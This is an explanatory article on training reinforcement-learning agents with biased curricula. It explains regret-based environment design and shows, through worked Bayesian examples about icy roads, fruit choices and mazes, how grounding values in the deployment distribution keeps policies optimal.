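# Training a reinforcement-learning agent on a biased distribution while keeping it optimal for deployment

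## Why train an agent on situations in different proportions from those it will meet?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Most agents train in a simulator before real-world use, and the simulator's designer decides which situations they practise on. Designers often present hard or rare situations more frequently than they will occur in use, because an agent trained this way tends to learn faster and cope better when things go wrong.

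*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) uses a self-driving car on icy roads as an example of what can go wrong. Ice is rare where the car will drive, and the car can rarely detect it in advance. If one day in a hundred is icy and training copies the real weather, ten thousand simulated days include only about a hundred with ice, and the car may drive well on average but be unable to handle a skid. So the designer makes ice common in training. The car then gets practice on ice, but it also learns that any stretch of road may well be icy, so it drives very slowly in fine weather.

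### What the agent maximises, and what it can see

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. At each step t the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward r_t. Its policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A value function V gives the return the agent can expect from some point onward if it keeps to its policy. Many training algorithms learn an estimate of V, then make an action more likely if it turns out better than the estimate and less likely if it turns out worse.

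The state of the environment is everything that, together with the agent's action, determines what happens next. The agent often sees only part of it. For example, a camera may show a bend in the road but not the ice on it. Such a task is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An earlier observation may contain something that the current one leaves out, so the agent does better to act on its history h, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. In practice, a neural network with memory condenses the history as the episode goes on.

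### Levels and curricula

A POMDP describes a single environment. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues described a whole family of environments by adding a set Θ of free parameters, and called the result an underspecified POMDP. One setting θ of these parameters fills in whatever the designer left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze or the friction of a road surface, and so yields one ordinary POMDP, called a level. Their definition also lets the parameters change from step to step, but in the car example one setting holds for the whole episode. The deployment distribution P_dep over θ is how often each setting occurs where the agent will be used, and the training distribution P_train is how often it occurs in training.

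Domain randomization, the simplest way to train across a family of levels, draws every level from one fixed distribution, often a uniform one. It has a good record in robotics, but the levels worth learning from may hardly ever turn up. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of random mazes that contain a locked door and a key. In nearly all of them the agent can walk around the door, so the door is just another piece of wall. The door blocks the way to the goal in only a few mazes, and only those teach the agent to fetch the key first.

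A curriculum changes P_train as the agent learns. Researchers usually describe it as a game between a teacher, which picks levels, and a student, which trains on them. Domain randomization also fits this description. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats it as the case where the teacher's objective is constant, so any level is as good as any other. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a coupling that complicates training with an adaptive teacher. The current curriculum determines the student's experience and the student's behaviour shapes the next curriculum, so the learning problem keeps shifting.

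### Regret

Which levels should the teacher pick? Picking those with the lowest return does not work, since the surest way to a low return is an impossible level. Dennis and colleagues saw this happen with a simulated one-legged hopper. An adversary could apply forces to its joints, and once the adversary had its full strength the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. They proposed that the teacher maximise regret instead. Writing U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ, and π*_θ for the best policy for that level,

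Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ).

Regret is zero on an impossible level, because even the best policy fails there, and on a level the student has mastered. This leaves the teacher with levels that some policy could handle but the student cannot yet. Dennis and colleagues point out that if quick solutions earn extra reward, the easiest of these levels tend to have the highest regret, so the difficulty rises as the student improves.

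Regret comes from decision theory, where it is used to make choices when the odds are unknown. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) gives the example of an ice-cream vendor who must place an order before knowing the weather. The table shows profit in dollars, with regret in brackets.

| Order | Cold day | Warm day | Hot day | Average profit, all weather equally likely | Largest regret |
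|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 (0) | 200 (300) | 150 (600) | 200 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 (50) | 500 (0) | 500 (250) | 400 | 250 |
| Large | 100 (150) | 300 (200) | 750 (0) | 383 | 200 |

A vendor who treats the three kinds of weather as equally likely orders medium. One who follows the minimax regret rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, orders large, because that order never earns over 200 dollars less than the best choice. But the rule doesn't account for how often each kind of day occurs. If eight days in ten are cold, one is warm and one is hot, the large order earns the least on average, at 185 dollars compared with 260 for the medium and 235 for the small.

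A regret-maximising teacher pushes the student towards this rule of minimising worst-case regret. Suppose the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and let R be the student's average regret on the teacher's mixture of levels. No level gives the student regret above R, or the teacher would switch to it, so R is also the student's worst-case regret. No other policy has average regret below R on that mixture, or the student would switch to it. Every other policy therefore has regret of at least R on some level, so none has a better worst case. The student need not compute regret. On a given mixture, the term U(π*_θ, θ) does not depend on what the student does, so maximising return also minimises regret.

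Dennis and colleagues proved this result for their own algorithm, PAIRED, in which a second agent stands in for the unknown best policy. They also proved that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that there is a clear gap in reward between success and failure and that some single policy can succeed on all those levels. In their experiments, PAIRED agents solved two hard hand-designed mazes in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained with domain randomization solved neither.

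### Replaying the useful levels

A teacher that must learn to build levels adapts slowly. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with random search. The paper's algorithm, Robust Prioritized Level Replay (PLR⊥), keeps a buffer of the levels with the highest estimated regret so far. At the start of each episode, it randomly chooses either to replay a stored level and train the agent on it, or to generate a new level, run the agent on it without training, and store the level if its score is high enough. Replay favours levels whose scores are high or out of date. The scores come from errors in the value function. One version, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent did better than the value function predicted. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the predicted value from the best return so far on the level. An earlier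 form of the algorithm, PLR, also trained on the new random levels. Theory supports dropping those updates. If a share p of training takes place on regret-maximising levels and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the equilibrium policy's worst-case regret can exceed the best achievable by up to 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), which reaches zero only at p = 1.

In a car-racing simulator, PLR⊥ beat PLR with half as many updates on 20 tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits, and both did better than domain randomization. However, the theory only describes the policy at equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues state that training is not guaranteed to reach equilibrium.

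The scores are also rough estimates of regret. Mead and colleagues observe that positive value loss is high where the student does better than expected, which is not what one would expect on a hard level, and that maximum Monte Carlo can't register anything until the student has had at least one good run. Both scores therefore tend to favour levels that the student already solves most of the time. *No Regrets* (2024) attributes the weak results of regret-based curricula to these estimates. In a simulated navigation task, a score close to true regret, available only because the experimenters restricted it to solvable levels, did about as well as the paper's own method, which favours levels that the student solves about half the time. All the methods had similar success rates over the whole range of levels but differed on the hardest ones, which are the reason to use a curriculum for a car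 that must survive the occasional patch of ice.

### What the agent can find out before it must act

Any score the teacher uses moves P_train away from P_dep. For many parameters this does no harm. For example, a car trained mostly on hairpin bends still has no reason to brake when it sees a straight road ahead. The shape of the track is discoverable, because the observations reveal it in time.

Ice is different because a million laps can teach the car how often it occurs, but not whether there is any on the next bend. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, as opposed to the kind that more data would remove. Jiang and colleagues call a parameter aleatoric, or hidden, after a given history if that history doesn't determine its value. This can happen because the environment is random or because finding out the value is impractical. For example, a driver could test every metre of road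 for ice on foot, but the lap would take far too long.

Which parameters are hidden can change as the agent acts. After a car crosses a piece of track, it has evidence of whether that piece was icy, but too late to adjust how it drove there. In a maze, exploration will eventually reveal where the goal is, but the agent has to turn left or right at the first junction before it knows, and the better turn depends on where goals usually lie.

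Hidden parameters also weaken the case for minimax regret. The theorem about succeeding wherever success is possible assumed that a single policy can do so, and there may be none. If two levels look alike but require different actions, no single policy can match the policies made for each level, which are what regret compares the student with. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls the part that no policy can remove "irreducible regret". Where there is a lot of it, the minimax regret policy may do badly on a large share of the other levels, according to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). The ice-cream vendor also can't avoid some regret without a forecast. Where most days are cold, the order that minimizes worst-case regret earns less than either of the other orders on most days.

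### The problem

In their 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues formalized this difficulty and named it curriculum-induced covariate shift. ("Covariate shift" means a mismatch between the inputs a system trains on and those it meets in use.) The shift is harmful when, after some history, the best policy under P_train differs from the best policy under P_dep. One remedy, naive grounding, draws the hidden parameters from P_dep for every training level, but then the teacher can no longer add extra ice, and the car again trains on only a hundred icy days. Jiang and colleagues wanted to keep the extra ice and still have the car drive properly in ordinary weather. This requires choosing levels with a bias while judging each decision by its grounded value, which is the expected return if the hidden parameters follow P_dep, given what the agent has seen so far. Their algorithm, SAMPLR, adds such a correction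 to PLR⊥.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by which part of the interaction changes and by whether it changes between training and deployment, during ongoing interaction, or both. Under this taxonomy, a surplus of icy roads in training is a shift in the initial state, which includes the layout of the scene. The shift occurs between training and deployment, and also during training if the curriculum keeps changing. Unusually, the designer causes this shift deliberately, controls P_train, and often knows P_dep as well, for example from weather records or the rules of a game of chance.

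## How does the value of an action depend on the history and on the assumed distribution?

A car comes to a stretch of road that is either icy or dry and has to choose a speed. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and loses 20 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns 4 on either. The probability of ice is P_dep(ice) = 0.05 in deployment, but the curriculum raises it to P_train(ice) = 0.5 in training.

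If p is the probability of ice, driving fast is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p on average, which is more than the 4 from driving slowly whenever p is below 0.2. At the deployment frequency, the expected value of driving fast is 8.5, so an agent that uses this frequency drives fast. At the training frequency it is −5, so an agent that has learned that frequency drives slowly and earns 4.5 less on average per stretch in deployment.

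Now suppose the car first taps its brakes. The wheels slip with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.1 on a dry road, where there may be loose gravel. How fast the car should go after a slip depends on both how much more likely slips are on ice and how likely ice was before the slip.

### The grounded value

Let V(π | h, θ) be the expected future return of policy π after history h on a level with parameters θ. The grounded value averages this over the possible settings, each weighted by its probability given the history, with P_dep as the starting distribution:

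V_dep(π | h) = Σ_θ P_dep(θ | h) V(π | h, θ)

The weights are the posterior, which comes from Bayes' rule:

P_dep(θ | h) = P_dep(θ) P(h | θ) / Σ_θ′ P_dep(θ′) P(h | θ′)

The starting distribution enters only through P_dep(θ). The other two factors, P(h | θ) and V(π | h, θ), are conditioned on θ, so they don't depend on how often θ occurs. For example, a tap on ice causes a slip with probability 0.8 whether ice is rare or common. Replacing P_dep(θ) with P_train(θ) gives the value under the training distribution, V_train. This also changes the divisor, but the divisor is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best after a given history. Jiang and colleagues omit it and write the value as proportional to the sum of P_dep(θ) P(h | θ) V(π | h, θ).

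After a slip, the deployment posterior is 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 0.30. With a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.05, it is about 0.89. The table shows the consequences for each agent.

| History | Probability of ice, from P_dep | Value of driving fast | Choice | Probability of ice, from P_train | Value of driving fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tap yet | 0.05 | 8.5 | fast | 0.50 | −5.0 | slow |
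| Tap, no slip | 0.01 | 9.7 | fast | 0.18 | 4.5 | fast |
| Tap, slip | 0.30 | 1.1 | slow | 0.89 | −16.7 | slow |

The two agents choose differently only before they have any evidence. After one tap, they make the same choice as each other whether or not the wheels slip, although their value estimates remain far apart.

For both agents, a slip multiplies the odds of ice by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a tap without a slip multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 = 2/9. The odds start at 1 to 19 in deployment and 1 to 1 in training, so the second agent's odds stay 19 times as high as the first's, whatever the car observes. Evidence can still bring both agents to the same side of the threshold, which lies at odds of 1 to 4, but contradictory evidence may fail to do so. If the car slips on one of two independent taps, the probabilities of ice are 0.09 and 0.64, and the agents are again on opposite sides of the threshold.

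A driver who always knew whether there was ice would average 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7 in deployment. The policy in the formula depends on h but not on θ, so without any evidence it can average at most 8.5.

### How a value network absorbs the training odds

In practice, an agent rarely applies Bayes' rule explicitly. Its value network learns from the returns that follow each kind of history, so the proportions in the training data act as the prior. Of 1,000 training runs with a brake tap, 500 are icy and 500 are dry, and the wheels slip in 400 of the icy runs and 50 of the dry ones. A network that fits the average return of driving fast after a slip therefore learns (400 × (−20) + 50 × 10) / 450, or about −16.7. In 1,000 deployment runs, the wheels would slip in 40 icy runs and 95 dry ones, and the average would be about 1.1. The individual returns in the training data are correct, and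 only their proportions are biased.

The same averaging formula appears in research on a different problem, in which agents train on a limited set of levels and then do badly on new ones. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) treats a level as a fixed function from action sequences to outcomes, so the same actions on the same level always have the same result. One of its lemmas concerns a policy's value on a set of independently drawn levels, after a history that can occur in them. Averaged over the possible sets, given the history, this value equals the policy's value in the underlying environment. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) restates the lemma for single levels, where the average of the level values, given the history, is the value across the whole family. If θ labels the level, this is the formula for the grounded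 value.

Garcin and colleagues also point out that each level's value differs from the family's value by a level-specific amount, and that these differences cancel only on average. A network that predicts the value of every training level perfectly must therefore have learned to recognise the levels. In both papers, the lemma assumes that the levels come from the distribution of interest. If a curriculum draws them from P_train, the same argument gives V_train instead.

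### When actions count as evidence

The factor P(h | θ) has to account for the agent's actions as well as its observations. Let h_k be the history up to step k, and count rewards among the observations o. Then

P(h | θ) = P(o_0 | θ) × Π_k P(a_k | h_k, θ) P(o_{k+1} | h_k, a_k, θ)

where Π_k means the product over all steps so far. If the agent chose its actions from the history alone, P(a_k | h_k, θ) is simply π(a_k | h_k), which is the same number for every θ. It multiplies the top of Bayes' rule and every term at the bottom, so it cancels. For instance, if the car taps its brakes on 30% of stretches, the probability of ice after a tap and a slip is

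0.05 × 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

and the 0.3 drops out. The action still matters, because it determines what the car can observe next. A car that never taps its brakes never finds out whether they would slip.

In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) rely on the fact that the posterior after a given sequence of actions and rewards does not depend on the algorithm that chose the actions. They add that the posterior is well defined even if the sequence arose in an environment drawn from some other distribution, provided that the sequence is possible under the assumed one. This makes grounding compatible with a curriculum, because a history from a deliberately icy training level still has a grounded value. Jiang and colleagues' objective is the average of V_dep(π | h) over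 the histories that occur in biased training.

The cancellation fails if whoever chose the actions could see θ. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) gives the example of human drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that isn't visible on the road. A self-driving car may learn from recordings of these drivers without having the forecast. Suppose the drivers go slowly on 90% of icy stretches and 10% of dry ones. The action terms are then 0.9 and 0.1, which do not cancel. A recording of a driver going slowly raises the probability of ice in deployment from 0.05 to 0.32, so it is slightly stronger evidence than a slip.

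That inference is correct while the informed driver is in control, but it is wrong to apply it to the car's own actions. A car that does so may drive fast for no particular reason and then treat its speed as proof that there is no ice.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in a model fitted to the expert's behaviour, the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, it picks one at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves the probability of the action out of the posterior:

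P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Here ∝ means "proportional to". The first line is right for an expert who saw θ, and the second is right for an agent that did not. Ortega and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning already uses the second line, because it treats the agent as outside the model of the environment.

Evidence from the environment does not always correct a self-delusion. Vuorio and colleagues test imitators on a slot machine with five arms. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imitator that pulls an arm and wins nothing should lower its probability that this arm is the best from 20% to about 8%. If it counts its own pull as evidence, the probability instead rises to 33%, because the pull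 favours the arm by 6 to 1 and the missing payoff counts against it by only 3 to 1. In their simulations, imitators that counted their own pulls as evidence tended to keep repeating them.

The associations an imitator learns can become harmful when the distribution differs from that of the demonstrations. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated case in which the expert can observe the orientation of its torso and the imitator can't. The paper reports that the associations the imitator learned make it steer into walls whenever the wind changes direction.

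Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, examines the problem for models that learn from demonstrations to predict a future outcome and then infer the corresponding action. The required condition, which Yu calls behaviour sufficiency, is that, given the recorded history, nothing else the demonstrator knows affects the choice of action. The action terms then cancel.

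Yu uses two environments to prove what can go wrong when the recorded history omits something the demonstrator saw. In both, the demonstrator sees the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and chooses the action with the same number, but the toss is not recorded. In the first environment, the outcome equals the action, while in the second it equals the coin toss, whatever the action. In both sets of recordings, the action and outcome are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. Yet an agent that always chooses action 1 will get outcome 1 every time in the first environment and only half the time in the second. More recordings of the same kind would not help tell the environments apart, because both produce the same distribution of recordings.

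Copying the demonstrator's even split between the two actions doesn't reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour either, because the copied choices no longer match the coin. Adding the coin to the history restores the missing information. Likewise, to ground a driving policy on recordings of informed drivers, a designer would need either a record of the forecast or a model of how the drivers responded to it, but would need neither when using the agent's own histories.

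### An ice rate instead of a yes or no

The parameter θ can take more than two values. In the racing simulator that Jiang and colleagues use, each tile of the track is icy with probability q, independently of the others. The rate q varies between tracks, and the agent is not told its value. In deployment, q follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution. A Beta(α, β) distribution has density proportional to q^(α−1) (1 − q)^(β−1) and mean α/(α + β), so the average ice rate is 1/16, or about 6%.

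Suppose the car has crossed ten tiles and four were icy. For a given q, the probability of that record is q⁴(1 − q)⁶. The starting density is proportional to (1 − q)¹⁴, so their product is proportional to q⁴(1 − q)²⁰, which is a Beta(5, 21) distribution. Its mean is 5/26, or about 0.19, well below the observed 40%, because the starting distribution has the same effect as 16 earlier tiles, one of them icy. In general, N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones turn Beta(α, β) into Beta(α + N₊, β + N₋).

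If all ice rates had been equally likely in training, the starting distribution would have been Beta(1, 1), and the same ten tiles would give Beta(5, 7), with a mean ice rate of 0.42. With the payoffs from the earlier example, driving fast over the next tile is worth 4.2 under the deployment distribution and −2.5 under this training distribution. An agent that assumes the deployment distribution therefore still drives fast, by a small margin, while one that assumes the training distribution slows down. After 100 tiles, 40 of them icy, the mean ice rate is 0.35 under the deployment distribution and 0.40 under the training distribution, and both agents slow down.

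When the parameter is continuous, the sum in the grounded value becomes an integral over q. The posterior mean is enough to value a single tile, but the value of a longer stretch also depends on the posterior's spread, because all the tiles share one rate. For example, the probability that the next two tiles are both icy is 0.043, whereas squaring the mean gives 0.037. A simulation of the road ahead should therefore draw one rate from the posterior and use it to draw all the remaining tiles.

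The update is simple because the simulator records which of the crossed tiles had ice. If the car had to infer this from slips, the posterior would no longer be a Beta distribution, because each tap causes a slip with probability 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q.

### Acting in order to find out

So far, tapping the brakes has carried no penalty. To decide whether to tap when there is one, the car has to consider what it would do after each result. In deployment, a tap causes a slip 13.5% of the time, and the car then drives slowly and gets a reward of 4. Otherwise, it drives fast and gets 9.65 on average. The average reward with a tap is therefore 8.89 before any penalty, compared with 8.5 for driving fast without tapping, so the information raises the average reward by 0.39.

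A Markov decision process (MDP) is a task in which the agent sees the full state. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), the agent doesn't know which of several MDPs it is in and starts with a probability for each. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the state of a BAMDP as the physical state together with the history. The reward for an action and the probabilities of what happens next are both averages under the current posterior over the MDPs. They trace the idea to work from 1959 and 1967, while *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) credits Duff with introducing BAMDPs in 2002.

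Other accounts, including *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), use the posterior in place of the full history. This loses nothing useful, because the history matters only for what it reveals about the hidden part of the environment. Bertran and colleagues state the corresponding result for POMDPs: if two histories lead to the same probabilities for the hidden state, the best achievable value is the same after both. In the ice example, a tap that causes a slip followed by one that doesn't leads to the same posterior as the reverse order.

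The agent's later states include what it will know by then, so the best policy must "plan through its own learning", as Lidayan and colleagues put it. Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or take a penalty of 5 to crawl to a neighbouring bush, which is the better source of food in only 10% of cases. If later rewards count for enough, the trip is worthwhile, because the caterpillar can stay on the bush if it finds food and otherwise return to the weed and never leave again. If immediate rewards dominate, the best policy is to eat the weed and never visit the bush.

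Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet, and the value of information is what the history adds to or subtracts from that. In the ice example, the value of opportunity just after the tap is 8.5. The value of information is 1.15 if the wheels did not slip and −4.5 if they did, because a slip lowers the expected return even though it prevents a worse mistake. The average of these two values of information, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is 0.39, which is the value of the tap.

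A grounded policy is the best policy for a BAMDP that starts from P_dep. Jiang and colleagues note two differences between their setting and most work on BAMDPs. First, that work lets the agent adapt to an unknown task over several episodes, while SAMPLR is meant to produce a policy that performs well on a new level at the first attempt. Second, when a curriculum biases the hidden parameters in training, an agent trained on the usual BAMDP objective would learn biased posteriors.

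The bias also affects how valuable information seems. Under the training distribution, the car's expected value is 4 without a tap and 4.3 with one, so the tap is worth 0.30. If a tap subtracts 0.35, the grounded agent still taps and then drives fast on 86.5% of stretches in deployment, while the agent with the training odds skips the tap and drives slowly on all of them.

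## When does a biased training distribution change the best policy?

A biased training distribution usually changes an agent's value estimates when something about the level is still unknown, but it may leave the best action as it was. Jiang and colleagues therefore define a problematic shift by its effect on decisions. A curriculum-induced covariate shift is problematic if there is some history h for which

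argmax_π V_train(π | h) ≠ argmax_π V_dep(π | h)

where argmax_π stands for the set of policies with the highest value. One such history is enough. The surplus of ice in the earlier example is problematic because it changes the best speed before the car has tapped its brakes, even though it no longer does so after one tap.

Jiang and colleagues take P_train to be the distribution at the equilibrium between teacher and student, but the same comparison works at any other point in training. When policies tie, the two sets can differ and still overlap. If driving fast and driving slowly are equally good in training but driving fast is better in deployment, an agent that maximises its training value may still drive fast, but nothing in its training favours that choice.

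### When the bias does no harm

Suppose the history h identifies the level, so that P_dep(θ* | h) = 1 for a single setting θ*, and that P_train and P_dep give positive probability to the same settings. Then the bias does not change the value of any policy after h.

To prove this, take any other setting θ. Its deployment posterior is zero, so by Bayes' rule P_dep(θ) P(h | θ) = 0. If θ can occur in deployment, P(h | θ) must be zero. If it can't, it doesn't occur in training either, and P_train(θ) is zero. In both cases P_train(θ) P(h | θ) = 0, which leaves only one term in the training posterior:

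P_train(θ* | h) = P_train(θ*) P(h | θ*) / [P_train(θ*) P(h | θ*)] = 1

The division is valid because θ* occurs in training and can produce h. V_train(π | h) and V_dep(π | h) therefore both equal V(π | h, θ*), so the same policies maximise them.

Jiang and colleagues state in their argument that P(h | θ*) = 1, which is rarely true and stronger than the proof needs. A history includes chance events and the agent's own random choices, so it may be very unlikely even on the level that produced it. For example, a car might identify its track with certainty even though its particular sequence of slips on loose gravel had a probability of only 0.001 on that track. This factor of 0.001 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The proof only requires that no other level could have produced the history. Jiang corrects the condition in his thesis, where P(h | θ*) only has to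 be positive. The sums without the divisor then equal a constant times V(π | h, θ*), so they rank the policies in the same order.

The history doesn't have to identify everything, either. Let w(θ) = P_train(θ) / P_dep(θ) be the factor by which training over-represents a setting. Substituting this into Bayes' rule gives

P_train(θ | h) = w(θ) P_dep(θ | h) / Σ_θ′ w(θ′) P_dep(θ′ | h)

If w is the same for every setting consistent with the history, it cancels and the posterior is correct. A curriculum can therefore use any distribution of track shapes, as long as ice is as common on each shape in training as in deployment.

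A biased curriculum can change the best policy even if it matches the overall frequency of ice. Suppose trees line one stretch of road in ten, and in deployment 5% of stretches are icy, whether or not they have trees. A curriculum could put ice on 32% of the tree-lined stretches and 2% of the others, which still averages 5%. With the earlier payoffs, driving fast past trees is then worth 0.4 in training, compared with 4 for driving slowly. The agent learns to slow down whenever it sees trees, although driving fast there is worth 8.5 in deployment.

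A wrong posterior can still lead to the right decision. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) compares an agent that sees the full state with one that sees only the history. It proves that the second agent does as well as the first exactly when some action is best in every state that the history leaves possible, apart from states with zero probability. A biased curriculum does no harm in this case, because that action remains best however the curriculum weights those states.

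Suppose there are two actions, and each is strictly better in some state that remains possible. Meng and colleagues show that the agent then does worse on average than it would with the missing information. Some training distribution would also reverse its decision, since a curriculum could put nearly all the weight on the states that favour the action that is worse on average.

This test works for a final choice or for whole policies, but not for one step of a longer plan. For example, tapping the brakes to check for ice is not the best action in any state, because a driver who knew whether the road was icy would have no reason to do it. It can still be the best action for a driver who doesn't know.

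### Goals the agent can see

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent is given a goal in each episode, such as a location to reach, and can observe what it is. A curriculum might set distant locations as goals far more often than users will. Jiang and colleagues point out that their problem does not arise here, because the agent observes the goal. If the agent knows it must reach the north door, the best way to get there does not depend on how often the south door is the goal in other episodes. A curriculum over visible goals could still change the best policy if it also changed how often each goal occurred with particular values of a hidden parameter, as in the example with the trees.

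Even when a biased training distribution leaves the best policy unchanged, training may not find that policy. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which is about training language-model agents, analyses a task with two visible contexts. Action 1 is right in the first context and action 2 in the second, so the best policy is the same for any mixture that includes both. The policy's preference for action 1 is the sum of a term that depends on the context and a bias term that applies equally in both. If the first context is much more common, the agent can raise its average reward by favouring action 1 in both contexts.

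The paper proves that REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, converges to a policy that uses the context if the mixture is balanced enough. If the mixture is too unbalanced, the resulting policy has a general preference for one action and does poorly outside the training distribution. A designer who over-represents some visible goals therefore still has a reason to keep the others reasonably common.

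Whether a parameter is visible also depends on what the designer feeds into the network. Wang and Yang (2026), in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, study robots that learn by imitating an expert. Let S be a piece of context that the network's input Z omits. The probability of expert action A given that input is

P(A | Z) = Σ_s P(A | Z, s) P(s | Z)

Changing the data mixture can alter P(s | Z) even when the expert's behaviour in each full context, P(A | Z, s), stays the same. The best prediction of A from Z then changes too. In reinforcement learning, V_train depends on the training mixture in the same way.

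Wang and Yang give an example with four contexts, in which the expert takes a certain action with probability 0.05, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The robot's input cannot distinguish the first context from the second, or the third from the fourth. They calculate the best predictions for two training mixtures, and the results follow from their numbers:

| What the robot can tell | Expert's probabilities in the two contexts | Best prediction, first mixture | Best prediction, second mixture |
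|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 or 2 | 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.186 |
| Context 3 or 4 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.857 | 0.633 |

A robot that copies the expert's action probabilities would behave differently after training on each mixture, and more data from the same mixture would not remove the difference. A robot that always takes the likelier action would behave the same way whichever mixture of these contexts it was trained on, because both contexts in each pair favour the same action, and any weighted average of 0.6 and 0.9 is above one half. The example is an exact calculation on invented probabilities, and Wang and Yang did not train a robot on either mixture.

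### A choice between two fruits

Jiang and colleagues designed a task in which the hidden parameter does change the best action. The agent goes through a series of rooms and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Only one of them is correct on each level, and nothing in the rooms indicates which. The agent earns a reward of 3 for eating a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana, and nothing for the wrong fruit. Eating either one ends the episode, so the agent cannot use what it learns from the result.

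If the apple is correct with probability p, always eating the apple earns 3p on average and always eating the banana earns 10(1 − p). The apple is the better choice only if

3p > 10(1 − p), or p > 10/13 ≈ 0.77

In deployment, the apple is correct with probability 0.7, so eating it earns 2.1 on average, while eating the banana earns 3.0. The agent should therefore eat the banana, even though that will usually be the wrong choice. An agent that knew the correct fruit would earn an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1. Not knowing it reduces the average reward by 5.1 − 3.0 = 2.1, which matches Meng and colleagues' formula for two actions, here the smaller of 0.7 × 3 and 0.3 × 10.

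A small bias can change which fruit is better to eat. If the curriculum raises the apple's frequency from 70% to 80%, eating the apple earns 2.4 on average in training, and eating the banana earns 2.0. An agent that learns from these levels to eat the apple earns 0.9 less per episode in deployment than if it ate the banana.

### What minimax regret recommends

The mismatch would remain even if a regret-maximising teacher and its student reached equilibrium. Suppose the student always reaches the fruit and eats the apple with probability x. On a level where the apple is correct, the best policy earns 3 and the student averages 3x. Where the banana is correct, the best policy earns 10 and the student averages 10(1 − x). The student's regret is therefore

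3(1 − x) if the apple is correct, and 10x if the banana is correct.

Increasing x lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This gives x = 3/13, or about 0.23, and regret of 30/13, or about 2.31, on both kinds of level. The minimax regret policy thus eats the apple a little less than a quarter of the time. In deployment it earns

(3/13) × 2.1 + (10/13) × 3.0 ≈ 2.79

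compared with 3.0 for always eating the banana.

Training does not correct this because, at equilibrium, the teacher makes the two fruits equally good for the student. A student mixes them only if they have the same average return, so the teacher must make the apple correct with probability exactly 10/13. Every mixture then maximises the training value, but only always choosing the banana maximises the grounded value. This is a tie of the kind described above, so the shift is problematic even though the banana policy maximises both values.

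The loss of 0.21 is small because this minimax regret policy already favours the banana. The loss can be much larger in other tasks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* uses two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent but have the goal at opposite ends of the crossbar. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. At equilibrium, the teacher presents each maze half the time and the agent guesses, for an average return of zero. If the goal were on the left in nine out of ten deployments, always going left would average 0.8.

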